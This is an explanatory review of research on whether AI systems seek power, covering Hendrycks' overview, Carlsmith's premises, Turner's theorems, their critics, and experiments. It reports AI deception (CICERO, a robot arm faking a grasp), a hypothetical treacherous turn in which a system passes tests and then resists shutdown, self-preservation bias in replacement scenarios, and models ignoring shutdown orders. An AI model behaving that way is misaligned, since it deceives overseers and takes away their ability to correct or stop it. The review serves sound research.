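The overview has two main examples from AI:

- CICERO, an agent that Meta trained to play the board game Diplomacy, misled other players, for example by leaving its plans out of messages to supposed allies. Winning at Diplomacy often involves betraying an ally.
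- A robot arm had to grasp a ball while a camera watched. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to have grasped it.

The robot arm is as much an example of proxy gaming as of deception, because it found a position that scored well without needing to model what anyone believed. CICERO is closer to the worry about deception, although it was playing a game that rewards betrayal.

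Neither system behaved well to escape correction and then changed course, as in a treacherous turn. Hendrycks and colleagues discussed that possibility by citing research on Trojans, hidden behaviours in a network that appear only when something triggers them. In that research, attackers planted the behaviour by tampering with the training data. The research shows that harmful behaviour in a network can stay hidden from its developers, but not that a network would develop such behaviour by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues were more cautious about this last step, writing that an agent "could eventually conceivably" understand that people were testing it.

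### The "Treacherous Turn" story

The chapter's story combines several of these mechanisms. A company trains a new system to plan over long periods in virtual environments, and the system comes to understand that it is an AI in training. The company tests it for bias, taking more power than it needs, and other bad behaviour, and trains it further whenever it fails.

Eventually the system passes every test. The company thinks the system now has the goal of helping people, but it has only learned to behave well in tests. It has also developed self-preservation as an end in itself, and the extra training hasn't removed this goal.

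After its release, the system is very helpful because it understands that people would otherwise shut it down. Users come to trust it, give it more power and supervise it less. Once shutting it down would be extremely costly, it begins to pursue other goals and protects some of its hardware from being switched off. By the time anyone realizes what is happening, the system is difficult or impossible to stop.

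The company in the story tests for excessive power, much as the 2022 work on power aversion had recommended. The test fails because a system with the goal of passing it has as much reason to behave well as a system that is averse to power. The story illustrates how testing could fail, but it isn't evidence that testing will fail, because it assumes that the system has a lasting goal of self-preservation and hides it well enough to pass every test.

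### What the overview suggested

Some of the suggestions would prevent the situation at the end of the story. Hendrycks and colleagues thought companies shouldn't put AI systems where shutting them down would be extremely disruptive, such as in critical infrastructure. They also thought an AI shouldn't accept an open-ended request like "make as much money as possible" until research has conclusively shown that this is safe.

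The overview also called for countries, including the US, the UK and China, to set up a shared off-switch that could quickly deactivate AI systems around the world. It proposed making companies that rent out computing power legally liable for unsafe agents on their machines, but acknowledged that this would do little if a rogue AI could easily fool or bypass monitoring.

They listed four areas for technical research:

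- making the AIs that supervise other AIs harder to fool;
- making models report their internal "beliefs" honestly;
- understanding what happens inside a model;
- finding and removing hidden abilities, such as a capacity for deception.

Power aversion, which had tied for the highest score in the 2022 paper, isn't on this list. A better understanding of a model's internals or honest answers from the model might reveal that it was seeking power. But a researcher who read only the overview wouldn't learn that anyone had proposed training models to avoid excess power.

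### From six premises to three

The section on power-seeking draws heavily on the work of Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he divided the argument into six premises about what would happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The premises concern systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power.

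Hendrycks and colleagues summarized the argument in three premises, which they called "plausible but not certain":

| Six premises (2021), shortened | Probability | Nearest premise in the overview (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | None |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | There will be strong incentives to build powerful AI agents. |
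| 3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | It is likely harder to build perfectly controlled agents than imperfectly controlled ones, which may still look attractive to deploy. |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | Some imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans. |
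| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | None, though the conclusion mentions disempowerment as a possible result |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | None, though the conclusion calls disempowerment a catastrophe |

Carlsmith multiplied his six probabilities and got about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He asked readers not to put much confidence in the original numbers, because low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He also noted that such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity.

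The long version lets readers see where they disagree. Rohin Shah wrote in his Alignment Newsletter that he put in his own numbers and got 3%, then decided he had set the probability of one claim too low and moved to about 4%. He was still slightly below Carlsmith's 5%, mainly because he was more optimistic about possible remedies. Nate Soares, another researcher, disagreed with Carlsmith about the first premise, which the overview leaves out. In his comments on the report, he expected advanced AI considerably sooner than Carlsmith did.

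The overview also sets no date for its claims, which makes them harder to prove wrong. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether his claims were true.

The overview's second premise is easier to accept than the corresponding one in the table, but it supports less. A lift with a flaw that appears only above 60 degrees isn't perfectly controlled, but it may run safely in an office for decades. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways. He was much less sure how difficult it would be to build one that wouldn't do so in the situations it actually encountered, and his 40% estimate is for this question.

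A larger gap comes at the end. $1 trillion of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith thought that was very different from losing the world. Even after such damage, he gave humanity a 60% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. His first four premises multiply to about 14%, and the last two reduce this to 5%. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote only that power-seeking AIs "could lead to" disempowerment. That is a fair conclusion from their premises, but they did not say how likely it would be.

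An argument with fewer premises can still include the missing steps. In an appendix, Carlsmith gave a three-premise version of his argument, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again come to about 5%. He combined the later steps into a single premise about disempowerment that amounts to an existential catastrophe. He warned that compressing an argument can hide how many separate things must be true, though he also thought a long list of premises could make the final number too low.

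Writing for a wider audience did not require the omission either. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the premises in plainer language but keeps the claim that power-seeking will lead to permanent disempowerment separate from the claim that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

The overview's direct source was a different text, the shortened report that Carlsmith (2023) had announced in March in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He had cut the report to less than half its length for a book of essays. The philosopher David Thorstad also worked from this version and, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, called its argument "a leading formulation".

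The overview presents its three premises as reasons for "paying attention" to the risk, and they are enough for that. They would be less useful to someone deciding whether to spend money on preventing rogue AI or on preventing pandemics, because that person would need to know how likely each step is.

### Why evolution comes under AI race

The overview discusses evolution in the chapter on AI races, two chapters before the one on rogue AI. The material comes mostly from Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, published in March 2023. He argued that competition between companies and between armies would determine which AIs spread, and that the AIs that spread would tend to have traits that are bad for people.

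Natural selection doesn't require genes. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, it needs only three conditions, and Hendrycks thought AIs would meet all of them:

1. Variation: individuals differ. Companies and armies will want different AIs for different jobs.
2. Retention: each generation resembles the one before. Developers build new models from old ones and imitate successful rivals.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others. Customers adopt some AIs widely and abandon others.

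He then described how people might give up control. In his example, a company's AI writes advertisements from detailed instructions, and employees check its work. After the AI goes a long time without mistakes, the company drops the checks to save money. It then asks the AI for a new marketing campaign without detailed instructions, and gives it access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire to carry it out. Companies that refuse to do the same lose business to those that agree.

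The same competition could favour AIs with weaker rules. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it may earn more for its owner. An AI deeply embedded in a company's daily work is also harder to switch off, so it is more likely to remain in use.

Power-seeking could spread in this way too. Hendrycks reasoned that an agent with more influence and resources would be better at achieving its creator's goals, so people would adopt it more widely. In Omohundro's argument, by contrast, the agent itself works out that power would be useful. Selection can favor power-seeking even if the agent doesn't plan to gain power for its own sake, as long as the behavior gets it copied more often.

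Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, though, and they don't determine which traits will spread. One of the paper's examples is the web browser. Chrome replaced Internet Explorer largely because it worked better for users, and nobody lost control. If customers and regulators insist on AIs that are easy to switch off, selection could favour those instead. Hendrycks accepted that being useful would help an AI spread, and that unprecedented global coordination could stop the process.

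In reply to this objection, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that people have only "nominal influence" over the selection. They pointed out that OpenAI began as a non-profit but changed its structure in 2019 to raise money. Former employees then founded Anthropic to focus more on safety, and it too decided that it had to sell products. This is good evidence that competition changes companies, but weaker evidence that it will produce AIs that deceive people or resist being switched off.

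The word "selfish" also makes the argument look stronger than it is. Hendrycks used it for behaviour that helps an AI spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends it. In the overview, even an AI that automates a task and leaves many people jobless counts as selfish. Competition will quite likely favour selfish AIs in this broad sense, but it is much less certain to favour dishonest ones.

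If the argument is right, people could lose control without any single AI seizing it. Hendrycks thought it more reasonable to expect many AIs to improve gradually than one to take over suddenly. The overview moved in the same direction between June and October 2023. The June text of its rogue-AI chapter, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *Catastrophic Risks from AI #5* (2023), described a "fast take-off", in which one system rapidly becomes more capable than humans. The October text no longer used that phrase.

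The "Autonomous Economy" story in the race chapter describes the slower route. People delegate emails to AIs, then whole departments. Business becomes too fast for anyone to follow, so people hand over more decisions. They gradually lose the skills to run things themselves, and some begin to believe that AIs should have rights. When the AIs start acting harmfully, it is almost impossible to switch them off.

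In this story, the AIs' owners give them each new power on purpose, so the AIs don't need to take anything, and no one needs to be deceived at the start. All of the systems might therefore pass a test for power-seeking.

The remedies in this chapter therefore concern companies and governments. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested common safety rules, so that careless companies can't undercut careful ones, and human oversight of important decisions. They also suggested that countries might build advanced AI together, as European countries share the physics laboratory CERN. Hendrycks and his co-author had acknowledged in 2022 that competition creates pressure against limiting an AI's power, and common rules would ease that pressure too.

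## Did the cited theory show that AIs tend to seek power?

Hendrycks and Mazeika relied on a single mathematical paper when they wrote that "it has been shown" that agents have incentives to seek power. The paper was released in 2019 and published in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading ML conference. It proves the narrower claim that, in some simplified environments, an agent that always makes the best possible choice will keep its options open under most of the goals it could have. The theorem does not establish whether trained AI systems choose that well, or whether their goals resemble a random draw from all possible goals.

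Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) wrote *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to clarify a disagreement. Omohundro, Bostrom and others expected highly intelligent agents to seek power. Sceptics, including the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, suspected that people were reading human instincts into machines. Turner and colleagues left instincts aside and counted the goals for which each choice would be best.

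### Two doors

The cited theory uses Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model in reinforcement learning. An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions an agent can take, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. The discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0, only the next state's reward counts, and near γ = 1, later rewards count almost as much as earlier ones.

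Suppose an agent stands in front of two doors. The left door opens into a room that the agent can never leave. The right door opens into a hallway with three more rooms of this kind, and the agent can enter any one of them. Each room has a reward drawn independently from the same distribution, say a random number between 0 and 1. If the agent doesn't discount the future, only the room where it ends up matters. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are on the right, so the right door is optimal three times in four.

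The agent in this example goes right because the best room is usually there, not because it values having a choice. If the room on the left stands for shutdown, then by the same count the agent avoids shutdown under three-quarters of its possible goals.

Patience matters here because an agent with γ = 0 would compare only the left room with the hallway, and each would be equally likely to have the higher reward.

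### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it at a state s, they took many reward functions, worked out how well an optimal agent starting from s could do under each, and averaged the results:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, and V*(s) is the highest expected total discounted reward that any policy can achieve under R, starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't control it. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

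In the example, the left room has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random number between 0 and 1. The hallway has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers. This 3/4 is an amount of reward, so it would change if the rewards came from a different distribution. The chance that the right door is optimal is also 3/4, but it would stay the same as long as there were no ties.

Amodei and colleagues used a different measure, empowerment, in their 2016 list of safety problems. Turner and colleagues showed that it can miss real differences in control. For example, one restaurant might sell only set menus, where the starter determines the main course, while another lets guests choose each course separately. Someone who counts only the dishes available at each course will score the two restaurants equally, but POWER scores the second higher because its guests can get both the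 starter and the main course they like best.

POWER could also supply the measure that the 2022 proposals for power penalties lacked, but it is hard to calculate. Turner and colleagues released code that calculates it for small environments without chance events, which are far simpler than what an AI agent with access to a company's accounts would face.

Seeking more POWER isn't always optimal, even in the paper's own model, so it is not true by definition that optimal agents seek power. The paper gives an example in which one state leads to three possible endings and another leads to only two of those three. The state with three endings has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but going there is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

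### The theorem

The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose the four rooms have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are 24 possible orders, and the highest reward is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18. In any order in which the left door is better, swapping the left room's reward with that of one fixed room on the right makes the right door better. Each of these swaps produces a different order, so the right door is better in at least as many orders as the left.

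The full theorem replaces the rooms with the long-run patterns an agent can settle into, such as staying in one state or moving around a loop. If one set of patterns contains a copy of another set with the states relabelled, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. This is what Turner and colleagues meant by "most". The stronger figure of three in four comes from the example's assumptions.

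They applied the result to shutdown, which modellers usually represent as a terminal state that the agent can never leave. Because a terminal state is a single pattern and an agent that keeps running can usually reach many others, optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, a player next to a ghost can die at once or survive and reach thousands of other outcomes. Surviving is optimal for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

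Turner and colleagues also suggested that an optimal robot would tend not to break a vase right away, since an intact vase leaves more possibilities open. By their definition, leaving the vase alone seeks more power than smashing it. "Power-seeking" therefore has a much broader meaning in the theorem than in the 2022 documents, where the worry was about systems that gain more power than they need. The tendency proved in the theorem includes some harmless and even welcome behavior.

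### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem is about optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues pointed out that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. They described an environment in which one path leads to two endings that are easy to find. The other leads to three endings, but two of these depend on finding a single correct action among an astronomically large number. A perfect agent has more power on the second path, but an agent that has to learn by trial and error would have more usable power on the first.

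The theorem also counts every arrangement of rewards equally. Turner and colleagues compared this to a vote, and acknowledged in a footnote that some arrangements may be more likely in practice than others. Developers don't pick reward functions at random. If a developer has chosen one that makes shutting down on request optimal, shutting down remains optimal even if most rearrangements of that function would favour staying on. Turner and colleagues accepted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't establish how difficult alignment is.

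The result also depends on how the modeller describes the world. In the example, shutdown is one room out of four. If the modeller counted shutdown with the lights on and shutdown with the lights off as separate rooms, the left door would lead to two rooms, and the right door's share would fall from three in four to three in five. Such details hardly matter in Pac-Man, where the comparison is between one outcome and thousands. For a real AI system, there is no agreed list of outcomes to count.

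Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They wrote that they didn't yet formally understand when such agents would disempower anyone else. They also said they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power, though they expected their main conclusions to extend beyond the cases they covered.

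Hendrycks and Mazeika's sentence overstates the result because it omits these limits. The word "incentives" softens the claim a little, since an agent can have an incentive and not act on it. In their section on power aversion, they wrote more cautiously that strategic AIs with goals to accomplish "would have" instrumental incentives to gain power. But a newcomer who read only the list of hazards could easily think that mathematicians had proved something about AI systems in general.

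### From perfect agents to other decision-makers

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), two researchers at Oregon State University, replaced the assumption that agents are optimal with a property they called retargetability. Their paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, appeared within days of Hendrycks and Mazeika's. A decision-making process is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The settings could be a reward function or anything else that someone can rearrange.

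They returned to Pac-Man and simplified it to three outcomes: dying to the ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Two make death the best outcome and four make survival best. In general, if every setting that leads to death has n distinct rearrangements that lead to survival, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. This refinement gives the three-to-one ratio in the example with the doors.

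The proof assumes little about the decision-maker. It covers an agent that picks an outcome at random, because two of the three outcomes involve survival. It also covers a dial with six positions, only one of which makes Pac-Man die, but not an agent that makes the same choice whatever its settings. This generality makes the theorem more widely applicable, but "tends to seek power" may then mean little, because an agent that chooses at random has no goal for which it could want power.

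The conclusion also depends on whether the settings attach values to actions or to later outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discussed the start of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 adventure game in which the player has five possible actions. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the settings attach values to actions, most settings lead to death, because the other four actions are all fatal. If the settings attach values to later outcomes, most settings favour the ladder, because most of those outcomes require the player to be alive.

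Turner and Tadepalli thought that useful AI systems would be retargetable over outcomes, since people want to train one system for many tasks. They used the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* to show how retargetability might depend on ability. DQN, a well-known 2015 learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so no change to the rewards for items will send it elsewhere. Changing the rewards can redirect an algorithm that can explore three more rooms. It will stay in the first room for the key if the key is worth more, and leave for a sword if the sword is worth more. They speculated that better algorithms would generally be easier to redirect, and that this would eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world.

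On this view, the harmless behaviour of the systems of 2022 was only weak reassurance. Turner and Tadepalli wrote that those systems were safe because they couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown. This is plausible, but they labelled the step from a game to the real world as speculation. They also listed cases in which their results would not apply or would not be a concern, including an AI that shares human interests. For example, people might want a map-making robot to prevent its own deactivation.

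That year, Turner himself argued in an essay called "Reward is not the optimization target" that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce a system that pursues reward. Reward changes a network during training, and the network may come to pursue something else or have no definite goal. For example, a school that gives prizes for reading may turn a pupil into a keen reader who doesn't care about prizes. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledged the point in a footnote, saying that they used "reward function" somewhat loosely to describe a trained agent's goals. If Turner is right, a theorem about what most reward functions favour doesn't directly predict what trained systems will do.

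### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023), both DeepMind researchers, tried to close this gap. They accepted that an agent might not learn the reward it was trained on, so they considered every goal that would have led to the same behaviour during training and assumed the agent learns one of them.

They illustrated the idea with CoinRun, a game in which an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. An agent that pursues the coin and an agent that heads for the end therefore behave the same way, and training rewards them equally. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

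In their theorem, the agent reaches a situation unlike any in its training and can either shut down or carry on. It receives the reward for shutdown only once, but if it carries on, it can reach n other states and revisit them repeatedly. If its goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of those n states produces a goal that favours carrying on. The new goal still fits everything the agent did in training, because training never included either state. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is again three-quarters when n is 3.

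This result is closer to the worry about real systems, because it starts from what training can and can't determine. It still relies on strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar listed:

- The agent learns a goal during training, and each goal that fits the training is equally likely.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The agent cares a great deal about the future.
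- The agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that the possible goals are equally likely. Turner and colleagues had counted all rearrangements of a reward function equally, and Krakovna and Kramar did the same with the goals that training leaves open. Real training might favour simple goals, or goals similar to the ones it rewarded, and either could strengthen or weaken the result. The last assumption, that the agent never saw the shutdown state in training, also matters a lot. If developers switched the agent off during training and rewarded it for cooperating, the theorem would no longer apply. The theorem is therefore a good reason to include shutdown in training, but weaker evidence about how an agent trained that way would behave.

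*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to think that training could make goals that motivate power-seeking more likely than an even count suggests. It argues that a system with misaligned goals would behave well in training if it expected supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. The high reward it earned would then reinforce the goals that led it to seek reward. The argument is informal and assumes that the system already understands its situation. It describes how training could go wrong but does not estimate how often it would.

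### Off switches, coffee and hide-and-seek

Three other examples often accompany the theorem in this literature, and each supports a different claim.

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that goals such as self-preservation "often emerge" in complex systems, including many AI agents, citing "The Off-Switch Game", a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The paper analyses a mathematical game in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. A robot that is sure of its goal gains nothing by waiting. But if the robot is unsure what the person wants and expects them to choose well, it does best to wait and let them decide. The paper is good evidence that the incentive to resist shutdown depends on how a system is designed. But because its result comes from a mathematical model rather than observations of trained systems, it isn't evidence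 that self-preservation often emerges.

Russell's argument about the coffee-fetching robot concerns what an agent has reason to do, and the strength of that reason depends on the alternatives. A robot that expects its owner to send another robot for the coffee has much less reason to resist being switched off.

Only one of the three examples, OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, involved training a system and observing what it did. But the game had one fixed goal, so it couldn't show whether agents with many different goals would all seek power.

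### The philosophers' objections

By 2024, philosophers were questioning whether any of the theorems supported the conclusion people drew from them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) discusses the two main critics. David Thorstad examined the theorems from reinforcement learning and argued that they don't give strong support to fears of catastrophe. J. Dmitri Gallow, in "Instrumental Divergence", accepted that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubted that power-seeking is one of them. Both argued that nobody had yet given good enough grounds to think AI agents will seek power. As Tarsney notes, neither claimed to have shown that AI agents won't.

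Gallow argues that if "power" means the ability to achieve one's ends with no downside, then power is useful by definition, whatever those ends are. We can't infer from this whether an agent will do the things that people worry about, such as taking over computers or resisting its operators, because those actions have downsides and may fail.

Tarsney agreed with much of this and tried to rescue what he thought was right in the older idea. He noted that the theorems make specific assumptions, such as that an agent maximizes a discounted sum of rewards over time. He replaced these with a more general model, in which an agent makes a series of choices, chance also affects the result, and the agent cares only about the final outcome. The agent can have any preferences over outcomes, as long as it isn't indifferent between all of them. To represent ignorance about its goals, he assumed that each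 outcome is equally likely to be the one it prefers.

In this model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over the outcomes. Tarsney proved that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose one option over another if the first offers everything the second does and more. If the first option lets the agent improve on the alternatives in every direction, as extra money sometimes might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

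This makes Russell's coffee example more precise. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, which is all it could do if it no longer existed, and it can do other things too. Tarsney made a similar case for information, arguing that an agent that learns something can always ignore it and act as it would have anyway.

These results are general but don't apply very often. Real choices usually involve giving something up, so one option rarely includes everything that another offers. Tarsney therefore tried a looser comparison, which looks at how wide a range of outcomes an agent can influence and ignores which outcomes they are. It works less well. Suppose a contestant can accept a draw with a 1/2 chance of a holiday, a 1/3 chance of a car and a 1/6 chance of nothing. Or they can choose between two other draws:

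| Option | Holiday | Car | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single draw | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| First alternative | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Second alternative | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Someone who takes the alternatives has a choice of draws, so they have more power by the looser measure. But people who prefer the holiday will take the single draw and people who prefer the car will take an alternative, so if preferences are random, the option that gives more power is no more popular.

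Tarsney then proved that no measure can rank every pair of situations by power and also predict which one an agent with unknown goals will probably choose. For example, a canteen might serve one of four dishes at random and let a guest either strike one dish off the list, leaving the other three equally likely, or make one dish three times as likely as each of the others. A guest who likes everything except fish will strike off the fish. A guest who likes only the soup will make the soup more likely, because that gives a 1/2 chance of getting it, compared with 1/3 after striking off another dish. The more useful kind of control therefore depends on what the guest wants.

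That is a serious limit on the older argument, whose appeal was that people could use it to predict an agent's behaviour without knowing the agent's goals. It is less of a problem for power penalties, because a developer who wants to keep an AI out of the company's bank accounts can measure the relevant kinds of power without a single scale for all of them.

### When the prediction is strongest

Tarsney thought the argument was most useful for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal is easier to achieve from that position, so the problem of comparing different kinds of power largely disappears. An agent might still not seek such power if it already expected to do very well or if the attempt required giving up too much. He thought we might learn relatively little from instrumental convergence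 in a world with many powerful agents, where none can hope for that much control and seeking power is risky.

This does not fit well with the gradual route, involving many AIs, that Hendrycks expected in 2023. If he is right, the theory gives less support to the fear that AIs will seek power on their own initiative, and the argument has to rely more on competition between the people who deploy them.

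An agent can also seek power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagined friends ordering a pizza who are all so accommodating that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the order without having taken it from the others. He thought that when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power would come at least partly at the expense of others, but he left the formal question open. An argument that AIs would disempower humans also has to show that the power they seek would come at humans' expense.

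He was also unsure how much weight to give the wider argument for catastrophe, partly because it wasn't clear that alignment would be hard. But he thought that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. That is a reasonable judgement about precaution, but the theorems don't provide an estimate of 50%, because the probability depends on which goals training produces and what an agent would have to give up to seek power.

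An AI might also dislike seeking power for its own sake, even when power would help it. Tarsney suggested that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, we should consider this aversion as likely as an attraction to power, so agents might still lean towards power on balance. But developers know something about an agent's preferences because they choose how to train it. Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed research on power aversion to make such an aversion more likely, and the theorems do not rule out its success.

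## What have experiments on power-seeking found?

In 2023, Alexander Pan, Hendrycks and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games for measuring how much AI agents seek power or harm others while trying to win. The games gave researchers a practical way to measure power, at least in fictional settings.

The collection has 134 games and more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene the agent reads part of the story and picks an action from a list. Labels record the points an action earns, whether it breaks an ethical rule (such as one against killing, stealing or deception), how it affects other characters' wellbeing, and how much power it involves.

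Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, explain how the scoring works. Power means the ability to influence the state of the world, and it comes in four kinds: physical energy, money, influence over other characters' wellbeing, and social influence. For each kind, the scorer adds up the amounts in all the scenes an agent passes through:

Power(π) = average over playthroughs of (E_physical + E_money + E_wellbeing + E_social)

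Here π is the agent's policy, and each E is the sum for one kind of power. A final step rescales the results so that an agent choosing at random scores 100. The total is a little arbitrary, because there is no natural way to convert watts into money, but the benchmark also gives a separate score for each kind of power.

Mujtaba and colleagues ran several agents on ten of the games. The figures below are theirs, not those of the 2023 paper:

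| Agent | Points (% of those available) | Power | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 163.7 | 162.1 |
| Trained with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106.3 | 105.7 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 101.0 | 103.6 |
| Language model with an ethical prompt | 12.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 |

The agent trained only for points scored more than twice as many as the random agent, but its power score was also 64% higher. This trade-off is real within these games, though it may be partly due to the games' writers, who decided which actions earn points and may like to reward players for gathering money and allies.

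The artificial conscience in the 2023 paper is a second model that scores each action for immorality, harm to others and power-seeking. If a score passes a threshold, training subtracts a penalty from the value the agent assigns to that action. This is a fairly early example of training for the power aversion that Hendrycks and his co-author had proposed in 2022. Without the conscience, the agent gained more power than a random player. The conscience removed about nine-tenths of that excess while lowering the agent's score of 30 points by only about 2. Because the penalty covers all three kinds of harm, this result doesn't show how much penalizing power-seeking contributed.

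The language-model agents used LLaMA 2 7B, a small open model, whereas the 2023 paper used GPT-4. The LLaMA agents earned hardly more points than random play, so their low power scores may only mean that they played badly.

Mujtaba and colleagues also tried steering an agent without retraining it. As the agent plays, separate classifiers rate each available action and shift the agent's probabilities towards the more ethical ones. When the classifiers and the agent's own policy had equal weight, power fell to 96.4, but points fell by almost half, to 15.6. When the classifiers had all the weight, power fell to 87.9 and the agent earned no more points than random play. The artificial conscience achieved most of the same reduction in power but lowered the score far less.

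When the researchers used the same technique in reverse to steer agents with an artificial conscience towards harm, the agents' killing and deception rose nearly to the levels of the agent trained only for points. Whoever operates a power-averse agent may therefore be able to undo its training easily.

Reducing power-seeking in these games also tended to make agents deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the mild alternative to violence in the stories. Hendrycks and Mazeika had expected power-seeking and deception to go together. The games are weak evidence against that, since their writers chose which actions were available. Still, a power penalty could clearly push an agent towards some other harm.

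### Asking models about power

In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write large numbers of test questions, including some about gaining resources, keeping one's goals and avoiding shutdown, and recorded how other models answered. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarizes two of their findings. Larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals. Models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of answers guide the training, expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown.

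The second finding was an early warning that training models to be more helpful could also change their answers about being switched off. But those models were answering a questionnaire, and their answers had no consequences.

Researchers still use tests of this kind. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes a set of questions on "power-seeking inclination", with instructions to answer either as someone who wants as much influence as possible or as someone who is wary of it. In *Cortex* (2026), a model grades answers from 1 to 4, partly on whether they acknowledge the value of having power over people or important decisions, which someone could do without wanting power.

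A model can also learn to deny any wish to survive without changing how it makes decisions. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested for this by giving each model the same choice twice. They first told the model that it was the software in use and that a system with slightly better test scores might replace it, then told it that it was the replacement. The two systems' scores stayed the same, so a consistent adviser would make the same recommendation both times. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system in the first role but installing the new one in the second.

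Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models did this more than 40% of the time. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast. In the role of the old system, models often invented costs of switching that they dismissed in the other role. They did this most when the two systems had nearly equal scores, which is when keeping the old system is easiest to justify. The bias persisted in a version where the old system was a known security risk, and six models had rates between 31% and 78%.

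Role-play could explain much of this. A model told that it is the old system may generate arguments for that system because the prompt gave it that role. The prompts did affect the results. When the researchers told one Qwen model that it should accept replacement, its rate fell from 76.6% to 32.1%. For the version of that model trained to reason at length, the rate fell from 33.2% to 19.7% when it was told only that this was an evaluation.

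A low rate doesn't always reflect good judgement either. In a test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some that scored worse. Migliarini and colleagues thought its safety training might have overcorrected.

### Orders to shut down

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a more practical test, in which they tried to switch models off. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI and Grok 4 from xAI, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

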